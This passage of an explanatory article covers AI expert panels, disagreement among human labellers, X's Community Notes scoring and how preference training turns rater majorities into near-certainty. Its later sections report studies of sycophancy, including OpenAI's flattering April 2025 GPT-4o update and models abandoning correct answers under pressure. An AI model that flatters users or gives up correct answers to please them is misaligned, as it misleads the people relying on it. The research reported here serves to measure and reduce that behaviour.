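Lorenz and Fritz mainly wanted to find out whether models could replace the experts. A Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The models' answers for all the experiments in the paper cost about $530.

Each panel consisted of five copies of the same model, each told to play a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Another copy served as the facilitator.

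To measure accuracy, the study needed known quantities, so it used three published tests of how well AI agents find, exploit or fix security flaws. The panel saw the success rates of all but one agent and estimated the missing rate. For GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, and the average error was about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of between 12 and 20 points.

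These estimates are good, but they are not evidence for the Delphi method, because the panel answered only once here and received no feedback. The result shows only that the average of five answers from a well-informed model can be accurate. On one of the three tests, the correlation also overstates the models' skill. Agents in that test were far better at fixing flaws than at finding them, so predicting only the average for each type of task would have produced a correlation of 0.79.

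The estimates became almost useless when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests. The correlation fell to 0.30 on one test and to −0.22 and −0.40 on the other two. Negative correlations can arise because leaving out a strong agent's result lowers the average of the rest, so anyone who guesses near that average will guess too low for strong agents and too high for weak ones.

The result shows that the models relied on what they knew about the named agents. A human expert would approach the task the same way, and would have done no better with a list of anonymous numbers. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the scores on one test without supplying the other agents' results, the errors were about three to four times as large, so the models had not simply memorised the scores. But a developer should expect much less from such a panel on a subject that the models' training text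 hardly covers.

The models were worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Each panellist also gave a range of plausible values, and these contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated.

Their repeat of Barrett's ransomware study, which used two full rounds, shows the effect of feedback. For a question about the size of ransoms, the information sheet gave an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay and listed the share who pay as 30%. The human experts took the question to be about victims who pay. Four of the five Claude panellists instead multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the question as the human experts had and answered $575,000.

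The facilitator's summary mentioned that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest. The fifth panellist then cut its answer to $275,000, explaining that it had been an outlier. On the GPT-5.1 panel, the one panellist with the intended reading kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment, but the other four still determined the median. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist started within 6% of $550,000, a result that feedback had not produced.

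Giving the copies different roles produced little variety. In the first round of the ransomware study, different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while different models playing the same role differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Feedback thus makes correlated error harder to see. A developer who used only one model would see five experts in almost perfect agreement, although switching to another company's model would change the answer nearly nine times as much as switching roles.

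Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round answers and the disagreement between models, not by the spread of the final answers. Dalkey's students had given him a similar reason to distrust agreement after feedback.

The panels also diverged most where there was the least evidence. For the number of criminal groups that would use ransomware if they had a very capable model, the human experts' median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude's was 175. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 in a hotter world, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human specialists. Nobody yet knows which estimates are closer. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but there will still be no measurements to check their estimates of the quantities for which a panel is most needed.

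### Questions that suit a panel

*Group Judgment Technology* recommends Delphi where expert judgement is the best information available. It excludes mathematical problems and equipment design, because people working on those can check whether they are making progress. Rowe and Wright would use a statistical model instead wherever there are enough data to build one.

A developer who needs reference answers for a medical chatbot should look up the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller in the regulator's published limits rather than ask a panel. A panel would be more useful for deciding how soon someone with an unusual combination of symptoms should see a doctor, if no trial has compared the options. Specialists in different fields will have seen different cases, so they can learn from one another's reasons. If they all relied on the same textbook, further rounds would add little, and if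 the textbook were wrong, feedback would only make them more confident in the mistake.

Panels also suit forecasting questions, such as how many people will have diabetes in ten years. The developer cannot check the answer now but can record it and score it later to learn whether to trust the panel with similar questions.

A panel is much less help in deciding whether a doctor should respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment. It can report what its members think and, if they give reasons, why. A panel of doctors, a panel of patients and a panel of priests might each reach 80% agreement on a different answer, and the developer would still have to choose between them.

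## Whether disagreement among judges is error or information

When members of a crowd or a panel disagree, many developers treat the minority's answers as mistakes. They take a majority vote, estimate one true label by a method such as Dawid and Skene's, or drop the items that divide people most. A growing number of language researchers prefer to keep the disagreement, because it may show that a question is ambiguous or that people see the matter differently.

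Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early case for keeping disagreement among judges. They asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". Another said that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. Some workers chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents". The sentence hints that antibiotics treat typhus without stating it, so the split carries information about the sentence. A single label for each sentence would hide that the first is a much better training example.

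Aroyo and Welty also warn that detailed instructions can produce agreement without improving the labels. Under an earlier project's guidelines, annotators had to assume that people stay where they are, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital counted as placing her in the capital. Annotators who followed the rule would all have given the same answer, but most readers would reject it.

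Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as slips of attention, from what she calls human label variation, where more than one answer is plausible. She accepts that some questions, such as what the capital of Italy is, have a single right answer, but objects to assuming that all questions do. She cites research on judging whether one sentence follows from another, which found plausible variation in at least a fifth of the items.

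The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Aroyo and Welty write that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative", yet they score crowdworkers and medical experts for accuracy (81% and 79%, respectively) and discard workers who consistently disagree with everybody else. Plank calls distinguishing errors from useful variation an open challenge. The amount of each differs greatly between tasks and has to be measured.

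### Mistakes in the answer key

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2025), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues looked for mistakes in four data sets used to test language models. Each item pairs a source with a second text, and the label records whether the second text is consistent with the source. In one item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the second text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label, "inconsistent", was plainly wrong.

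To find such items, they had four language models, including GPT-4, judge 160 items from each data set using four wordings of the instructions, and averaged the results. When the models' answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the item themselves without seeing either answer, then discussed any disagreements.

| Data set | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Lower estimate for the full data set |
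|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The researchers agreed with the models in slightly under half of these conflicts. When the models were more than 95% confident, the original label was wrong over two thirds of the time. Confident disagreement from several models is therefore a good reason to recheck a label, but not to change it automatically.

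Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the nine models tested. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 rose from 0.81 to 0.93 and moved from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on other items from the same data sets, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth. It had probably learned some of the mistakes in its training labels, and repeating them had raised its score under the original test labels.

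The method probably exaggerates GPT-4's gain, however. Nahum and colleagues re-examined only the items where the models disagreed with the label, so a correction could only move a label towards the models' answer. Nobody checked the items where the models and the original annotators made the same mistake, and correcting those would have lowered the models' scores.

Much of the disagreement in these data sets was nevertheless error. Whether a summary contradicts its source is a question that usually has an answer, and careful readers of both texts can find it. The two researchers agreed on 76% of the re-examined items at first and on 93% after discussion. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers agreed barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.07, but Nahum and colleagues deliberately recruited workers with few qualifications and no training.

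### Physicians judging the same reply

Medical judgements are harder to sort into right and wrong. In HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians judge whether a chatbot's reply meets a written criterion, for instance on how it handles an emergency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

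Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in the labels to which physician judged and 15.8% to the criterion, since some criteria are easier to meet. The physicians' share is small because few of them were much stricter or more lenient than the rest, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. But two physicians could each approve 77% of replies and still approve different ones, so the small share does not mean that physicians are interchangeable.

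The remaining 81.8% is specific to the case. It includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between replies that both physicians noticed. We can roughly separate the two, because for a yes-or-no label the variance within a case is half the chance that two judges differ. That chance was about 22%, so the variance within a case was 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% that comes from some physicians being stricter than others leaves about 59 percentage points for disagreement over particular cases. The other 23 of the 81.8 points come from differences in quality between replies that the physicians agreed on.

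To look for causes, Borgohain and Mariathas used tags that other physicians had assigned to some of the conversations. The judges disagreed on 13.2% of cases tagged as having no uncertainty and on 28.0% of those tagged as having missing context or ambiguous wording. The odds of disagreement (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 in the first group and 0.280/0.720 = 0.39 in the second. The odds were therefore 2.55 times as high in the second group, although the rate of disagreement was only slightly more than twice as high.

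The physicians disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was genuine medical uncertainty, almost exactly the rate for cases with no uncertainty. Unsettled science may not have increased disagreement because the physicians were judging replies rather than making diagnoses. Two physicians who both know that the evidence is inconclusive can easily agree that a good reply should admit it. Consistent with this, among the types of criteria, disagreement was lowest for those about hedging, at 19.2%.

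Missing information is therefore the best-supported cause, but it explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians agreed more often than not in every group, including 72% of the time when context was missing, and they still disagreed 13% of the time when no uncertainty was recorded. Medical specialty, the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion also predicted little.

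Some of the unexplained disagreement probably arises because individual physicians are inconsistent. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Xu and Jurgens cite research on four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. If a physician would change an answer next week, the developer gains nothing by preserving that answer as a point of view. But 94% of the HealthBench cases had only two judges, so a split vote doesn't show which answer was unusual, or whether either was.

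### Collapsing the answers to one label

A developer who can't explain why judges disagree still has to record something in the data set. A single label is the simplest choice, and it loses almost no information when the question is what the capital of Italy is.

Combining annotators' labels loses much more in GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments that people labelled with emotions. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives the example "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators each chose differently: excitement and joy; approval and relief; admiration; gratitude; and approval and desire. The published label kept any emotion that at least two of them had chosen, which left only "approval", an emotion that three of the five had not chosen.

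A model trained on these combined labels predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did. It had learned what the researchers' rule tends to produce, while the annotators had said what they thought. The model had not become better than people at recognising emotions.

Collapsing the votes into one label also discards the margin. Some developers avoid close votes by deleting the disputed items. Plank points out that this wastes data and can produce a worse model, trained only on easy cases.

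### Training on the label distribution

Another approach keeps the label distribution, meaning the share of labellers who gave each answer, and trains the model to predict it. Suppose that six of ten raters call a claim true and four call it false. The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, is

−[0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the model's prediction that a rater will say "true", and ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is 0.98 if the model predicts 0.9, and falls to its minimum of 0.67 if the model predicts 0.6. The slope is −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model's prediction towards the raters' split.

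The result, 0.6, is a share of raters, not the probability that the claim is true. For the claim that memory works like a video camera, the best prediction of the answers in the telephone survey mentioned earlier is 0.63, although memory researchers reject the claim.

A developer needs to know how reliable raters are to turn their votes into a probability that a claim is true. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false before the vote, and ten raters judge it independently. Six call it true and four call it false, so the label distribution is 0.6 for true. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the odds that the claim is true are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4, or a probability of 84%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same votes give odds of (0.4/0.6)² = 0.44, or a probability of 31%.

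When a question is about the raters themselves, such as how many people find a joke offensive, the developer wants to know what share say yes. But ten raters are too few to measure that share well. If six of ten randomly chosen people say yes, the share in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers to their medical sentences became stable only with 15 to 20 workers per sentence. A model can make up for some of the error from having few raters per item by learning from many similar items.

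A distribution of workers' answers includes careless ones. If two of ten workers click at random, their answers look like doubt about the question. The distribution also doesn't show who gave which answer, unless the developer keeps the individual labels. A 60–40 split could come from one mixed crowd or from two groups that each agree among themselves, and a developer who wants to know whom a joke offends needs to know which.

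### Agreement between people who usually disagree

On the social network X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write Community Notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if enough contributors "from different points of view", meaning people who usually disagree, rate it helpful.

Under the original rule, a note needed a helpful rating from at least 84% of its raters, so a large enough political camp could get its own notes published. In February 2022 the company switched to a scoring model that predicts each rating. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give it as

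r_un = μ + h_u + i_n + f_u × g_n

A rating r of note n by user u is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts it by adding up four terms:

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- h_u is how lenient this rater is.
- i_n is how helpful people find this note once the other terms have been accounted for.
- f_u × g_n is the match between the rater's viewpoint (f_u) and the note's (g_n). It is positive if they lean the same way and negative if they lean in opposite directions.

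The program isn't given anyone's politics as input. It fits all these numbers together to bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones, with a penalty for large values. People who tend to rate the same notes the same way end up with similar viewpoints. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40.

Suppose that μ is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient (h_u = 0), and they form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp rates a partisan note 1, and everyone in the second rates it 0. Ignoring the penalty, the numbers that fit are i_n = 0.2 and g_n = 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. The note stays hidden, even if the first camp supplies 90% of the raters. If another note averages 0.9 from the first camp and 0.7 from the second, its i_n is 0.5 and its g_n is 0.1, so X publishes it.

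Representing each viewpoint with a single number is a simplification. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one to avoid fitting accidental patterns in the ratings, and expects to add more as the data grow. Until then, X has to place people on one scale even if they divide one way over immigration and another way over vaccines.

The formula does not take truth into account, so it can pass a false note that appeals to both camps or reject a true note that one camp resents. Still, the notes have done well where researchers checked them. Homeland Security News Wire's *X's Crowdsourced Tool to Counter COVID Untruths mainly accurate, credible* describes a study of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines, in which reviewers including a virologist and an infectious-disease doctor rated 97% of the notes accurate. Vaccines are a favourable subject, though, because volunteers could link to a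 large body of published research.

There is less evidence that the new rule itself made the notes better. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), ten outsiders judged 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

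Coverage is the larger problem. Bertani and colleagues report that only about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note ever display one. Displayed notes arrive 26 hours after the post on average, but half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. In October 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, the watchdog NewsGuard examined 189 posts on X that repeated false claims about the vote. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that 13 of them carried a note. One post without a note misrepresented a court-ordered extension of voting hours in Texas as fraud and had been up for more than seven months.

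*Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation* (Mündges, 2026), which presents proposals from European fact-checkers, argues that requiring agreement across camps lets partisans "hold facts hostage". This is a fair description of what happens when a correction embarrasses one side. But a platform that dropped the requirement would have to decide whose judgement to trust instead, and many users would reject its choice. A developer who chose reference answers by the same rule would leave out many of the true answers people fight over, so a model trained only on what passes would learn little about them.

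The disagreement that the rule relies on can also shrink. In September 2022, X began to let new contributors write notes only after their ratings had matched enough final outcomes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters in the smaller camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after, the correlation between ratings and the match in viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers suspect that people in the minority had begun to rate the way they expected the majority to.

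Bertani and colleagues had found a similar narrowing after the February change, and they suggest that contributors may have learned to consider views outside their own camp. Both studies compare one period with another, so other changes on the platform could explain the narrowing. The ratings alone can't show whether people had become fairer or had become better at guessing which side would win.

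### Predicting how people will split

If language models could predict how people would disagree about a label, developers could find disputed items without paying ten people to label each one. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models of several sizes on judgments of hate speech, emotions in Reddit comments, and which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. The researchers asked each model what share of people would give a certain label, then compared its answer with the labels people had given.

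The models were only moderately good at predicting which items would divide people. The best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement for each data set ranged from 0.18 for ambiguous emotions to 0.46 for hate speech. It was 0.23 for judgements of chatbot replies, the kind of judgement that preference training relies on. Even perfect predictions would score below 1, because a handful of labels gives only a rough measure of how a larger group would split.

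The models did worse on items chosen because at least a third of the annotators had dissented. Their estimates were off by an average of 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the task and the prompting method. A program that answered "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17. That comparison is a little unfair, because the models had no information about how the items were chosen, but it shows how often they predicted agreement when the annotators disagreed.

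Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did especially badly on these divisive items, coming closer to the human split than comparable preference-trained models in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues examined a small sample of their reasoning and found that the models tended to assume everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. Making these models reason for longer rarely helped, but it did help to ask the preference-trained models to think step by step.

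Small models trained on thousands of human labels were better than the large ones at predicting which examples of hate speech and emotion people would disagree about, with correlations of up to 0.55, but they were useless for chatbot replies. The large models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. To find out, a developer would still need some items that many people had labeled.

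A model's confidence that a label will win a majority vote does not measure how many people agree on that label. If 60% of people choose a label, a model that predicts with 100% confidence that it will win is right about the winner. Reading that 100% as the level of agreement would overlook the 40% who chose differently.

### Changing the conditions of judgement

A developer can learn what kind of disagreement an item produces by changing the conditions under which people judge it. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to see a doctor within a week, and half of a group of physicians call the reply safe. Two physicians picked at random will then disagree 50% of the time.

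The developer recruits more physicians and assigns them at random to four groups. One group judges the item as it stands. Another also receives the patient's age and medical history, a third receives a version of the question that defines "safe", and the last gets ten minutes instead of one. Everyone works alone, without seeing anyone else's answer, because Delphi panels show that feedback alone can produce agreement.

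If 5% of the physicians who saw the medical history call the reply safe, two of them chosen at random will disagree 9.5% of the time. In that case, most of the original disagreement came from missing evidence, and the developer should add the history to the item. If the extra time has the same effect, the first group was hurrying, and its minority votes were mostly mistakes. Asking some physicians the same question again a month later would show how much of the split comes from individual physicians being inconsistent.

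Researchers have run parts of this test. The HealthBench figures suggest that more context would help, but nobody added the missing context to the same cases to see whether disagreement fell. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of machine translation in which detailed instructions raised agreement. The two researchers who rechecked benchmark labels also agreed far more after a second look, but they discussed the items, so one may sometimes have given way to the other.

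A bad instruction can also reduce disagreement, as the rule about Monica Lewinsky did, so less disagreement does not show that an instruction is good. The developer should therefore mix in some items whose answers are beyond dispute, a check that Fleisig and colleagues also recommend. If a new instruction raises agreement but lowers accuracy on those items, it has led people to agree on wrong answers.

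Rewording can also change what people are judging. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared the same outfits with the same descriptions. Some judged whether an outfit had certain features, and others judged whether it broke a dress code banning those features. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than that it had the features, perhaps because breaking a rule has consequences for somebody.

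If the physicians remain divided whatever the developer changes, the developer can ask each of them how likely the patient is to have a heart attack within the week. If some say 1% and others 10%, they disagree about a fact, and records of similar patients may show who is closer. If they all say 2% but only half consider that risk acceptable, they disagree about values.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, propose better training when labellers disagree because they misunderstood the task, clearer wording when the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when values differ. They add that clarifying the wording often involves a choice of values. If the developer defines "safe" as a risk below 1%, the physicians who all estimated 2% will agree that the reply is unsafe, but only because the developer has decided how much risk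 the patient should take.

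## Whether a model trained on judgements learns truth or approval

Preference training moves a model towards the answers that labellers prefer, and it can turn a small majority among the labellers into a near-certainty in the model. This helps when the majority prefers the true answer, but if it prefers a false one, the model can end up wrong far more often than its labellers were.

### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% chance

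Preference training first turns comparisons into scores. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% of raters prefer the answer "Philadelphia" to "Harrisburg". For the formula to yield 60%, the score of "Philadelphia" must be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The scores don't record why raters preferred an answer, so the difference is 0.41 whether they thought "Philadelphia" was true or liked its tone.

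If the developer then trained the model purely for high scores, it would always answer "Philadelphia", because even a tiny advantage makes one answer the best choice. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes this point with a 51–49 split, which also becomes all or nothing. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train for the highest value of

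average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β is the weight of the penalty. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out the best compromise between the two. For two possible answers, it comes to

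odds after training = odds before training × (odds among raters)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, training raises the raters' odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that started equally likely to give either answer now gives "Philadelphia" 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual penalty weight, β, between 0.01 and 0.1, so this is the mild end of normal practice.

The model's prior knowledge offers some protection, but the model has to start out very sure of the right answer for the effect to be small. The same training raises a 1% starting chance of saying "Philadelphia" to 37%, and a 0.1% chance to about 5%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that the effect nearly vanishes where the starting model is sure of its answer.

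The same amplification can clean up noisy labels. If 60% of raters preferred "Harrisburg" and the rest were careless, the developer wants a model that answers "Harrisburg" 98% of the time. Preference training acts here like a majority vote, so the model learns the wrong answer if most raters prefer it.

These figures describe an ideal result that real training only approaches. The reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, also generalises from one question to another. If raters often favour agreeable answers on some subjects, the model may score agreeable answers higher on subjects no rater saw.

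Amplification also makes models overconfident, because a model can become almost certain about a question that split its raters 60–40. Slocum and colleagues propose separating the penalty into two parts. One part controls how varied the answers remain, and at one setting the model would reproduce the raters' split. Their method improved calibration on multiple-choice tests, but a model that reproduced the split on Pennsylvania would still be wrong 60% of the time.

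### What raters reward

Several early studies looked at what raters prefer besides the truth. In one, from 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed people's choices between chatbot answers. According to Shapira and colleagues, people were more likely to choose answers that agreed with the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear sycophancy.

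In the same year, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo varied how assertive a model's answers sounded, and found that annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check answers that a model had produced before and after preference training. The trained model was no more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks.

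Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions, including some from TruthfulQA, and added an incorrect guess from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

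They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more sycophantic on the prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and more accurate on the rest. So the reward models favoured accurate answers on most of these prompts, but a developer who trained harder on their scores would have made the answers to the remaining third or so worse.

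Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared belief has the strongest effect when the person who asked the question also judges the answer. They did not test this, but ChatGPT users judge answers to their own questions whenever they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

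OpenAI added those clicks to its training rewards for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company believes several changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

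The test users' approval was part of the problem, since they judged the model by the same standard that had gone wrong in training. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. The company promised to add one and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user feedback is positive. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company would revise its training and its standing instructions to steer models away from flattery.

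Users' liking for flattery extends beyond that episode. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, which found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people giving advice did. When users of a Reddit forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still sided with that person in 51% of cases. Because the forum's verdict is a majority opinion, this figure measures how often the models disagreed with people rather than how often they were wrong.

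In experiments with 2,405 participants, people who had talked to a flattering model were less willing to apologise or repair a relationship, yet they preferred that model. Giving the model a more neutral tone made no difference. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* quotes the researchers' conclusion that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". A company that trains a model on what its users like would therefore be reinforcing this harmful flattery.

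### Whether preference training is to blame

Most researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, but few had compared models before and after it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using three small models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinion, and flattered users who asked for advice.

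| Test | Model | Trained on text only (%) | After imitating example answers (%) | After preference training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Abandons a correct answer | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Abandons a correct answer | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
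| Agrees with the user's opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Flatters when giving advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Flatters when giving advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Flatters when giving advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In *GPT stands for ‘General problem of truthfulness’*, Mickus similarly found some sycophancy in OLMo-2 models that had learned only from ordinary text. This makes sense because people who write to one another online often agree, and a model that predicts their writing will learn to agree too.

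The results are good evidence that a developer could not remove sycophancy by fixing preference training alone. They are weaker evidence about human raters. Tülu 3's developers, for example, got their preference labels largely from another model, GPT-4o. Models also often learn to imitate example answers from existing chatbots, so some of the flattery at that stage may come from an earlier model's preference training. GPT-4o's April update shows that a badly chosen reward can still do a lot of damage in the last stage.

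OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 were then trained further on problems that a program can check. OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%, though one might expect such training to make a model more independent. The model also abandoned correct answers slightly more often.

### Flattery in current models

The leading models of late 2026 are much harder to talk out of a correct answer on technical questions. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested them on the forces in trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up bridges and roofs. It gave each model correct work and a mistaken objection, and the model had to confirm that the work was right. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 98.5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%. The lowest-scoring model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did so in 46.5%.

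Some of those failures happen because a model can't solve the problem, but the commercial models still rejected the correct solution 12.4% of the time on problems they had solved themselves. The rate ranged from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, so developers have made progress.

Some older tests have become too easy to be useful. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), four recent models had sycophancy scores at or near zero on a set of questions based on Sharma's work. Scores also depend on how a test words the user's challenge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which rephrasing a user's assertion as a question substantially changed the measured sycophancy, and notes that most tests never vary such details.

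Progress is harder to see when the pressure is emotional or builds up over a conversation. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models on how far they gave in to social manipulation. Gemini 2.0 Flash and the much more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro had almost the same score, 1.43 and 1.42. By contrast, a single direct instruction reduced the average from 2.21 to 1.16, so the models could resist when told to.

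Such an instruction may make a model colder. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight models over ten turns. To explain their scoring, they imagine a team lead who suspects, without evidence, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and who wants to complain. A good reply would acknowledge the frustration and also say that nothing yet shows intent. In the tests, the models tended to give way under sustained pressure. When instructed to put accuracy first, they held to the facts but became cold and dismissive.

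Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately kept scenarios that another model had failed, so their results show how models fail but don't measure how often they fail in ordinary use. But developers have noticed the same trade-off. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" over its predecessor on sycophancy and on making things up, but it had a reservation about "wet blanket" responses.

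### When the model knows more than its judges

The judges in most of these tests could see the correct answer. In training, a labeller may have to compare two medical diagnoses or two long programs without knowing which is right. If labellers cannot tell and 60% of them prefer the more confident answer, the preference formula will train the model to sound confident whether or not it is right.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed helping such judges by having two AI systems debate. Each system defends a different answer and attacks the other's, and the judge picks a winner. They hoped that defending a lie convincingly would be harder than exposing one, so that even a judge with little knowledge could pick the right answer by following the argument.

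*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments since then. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without such an advantage, it did not reliably beat asking the judge without a debate.

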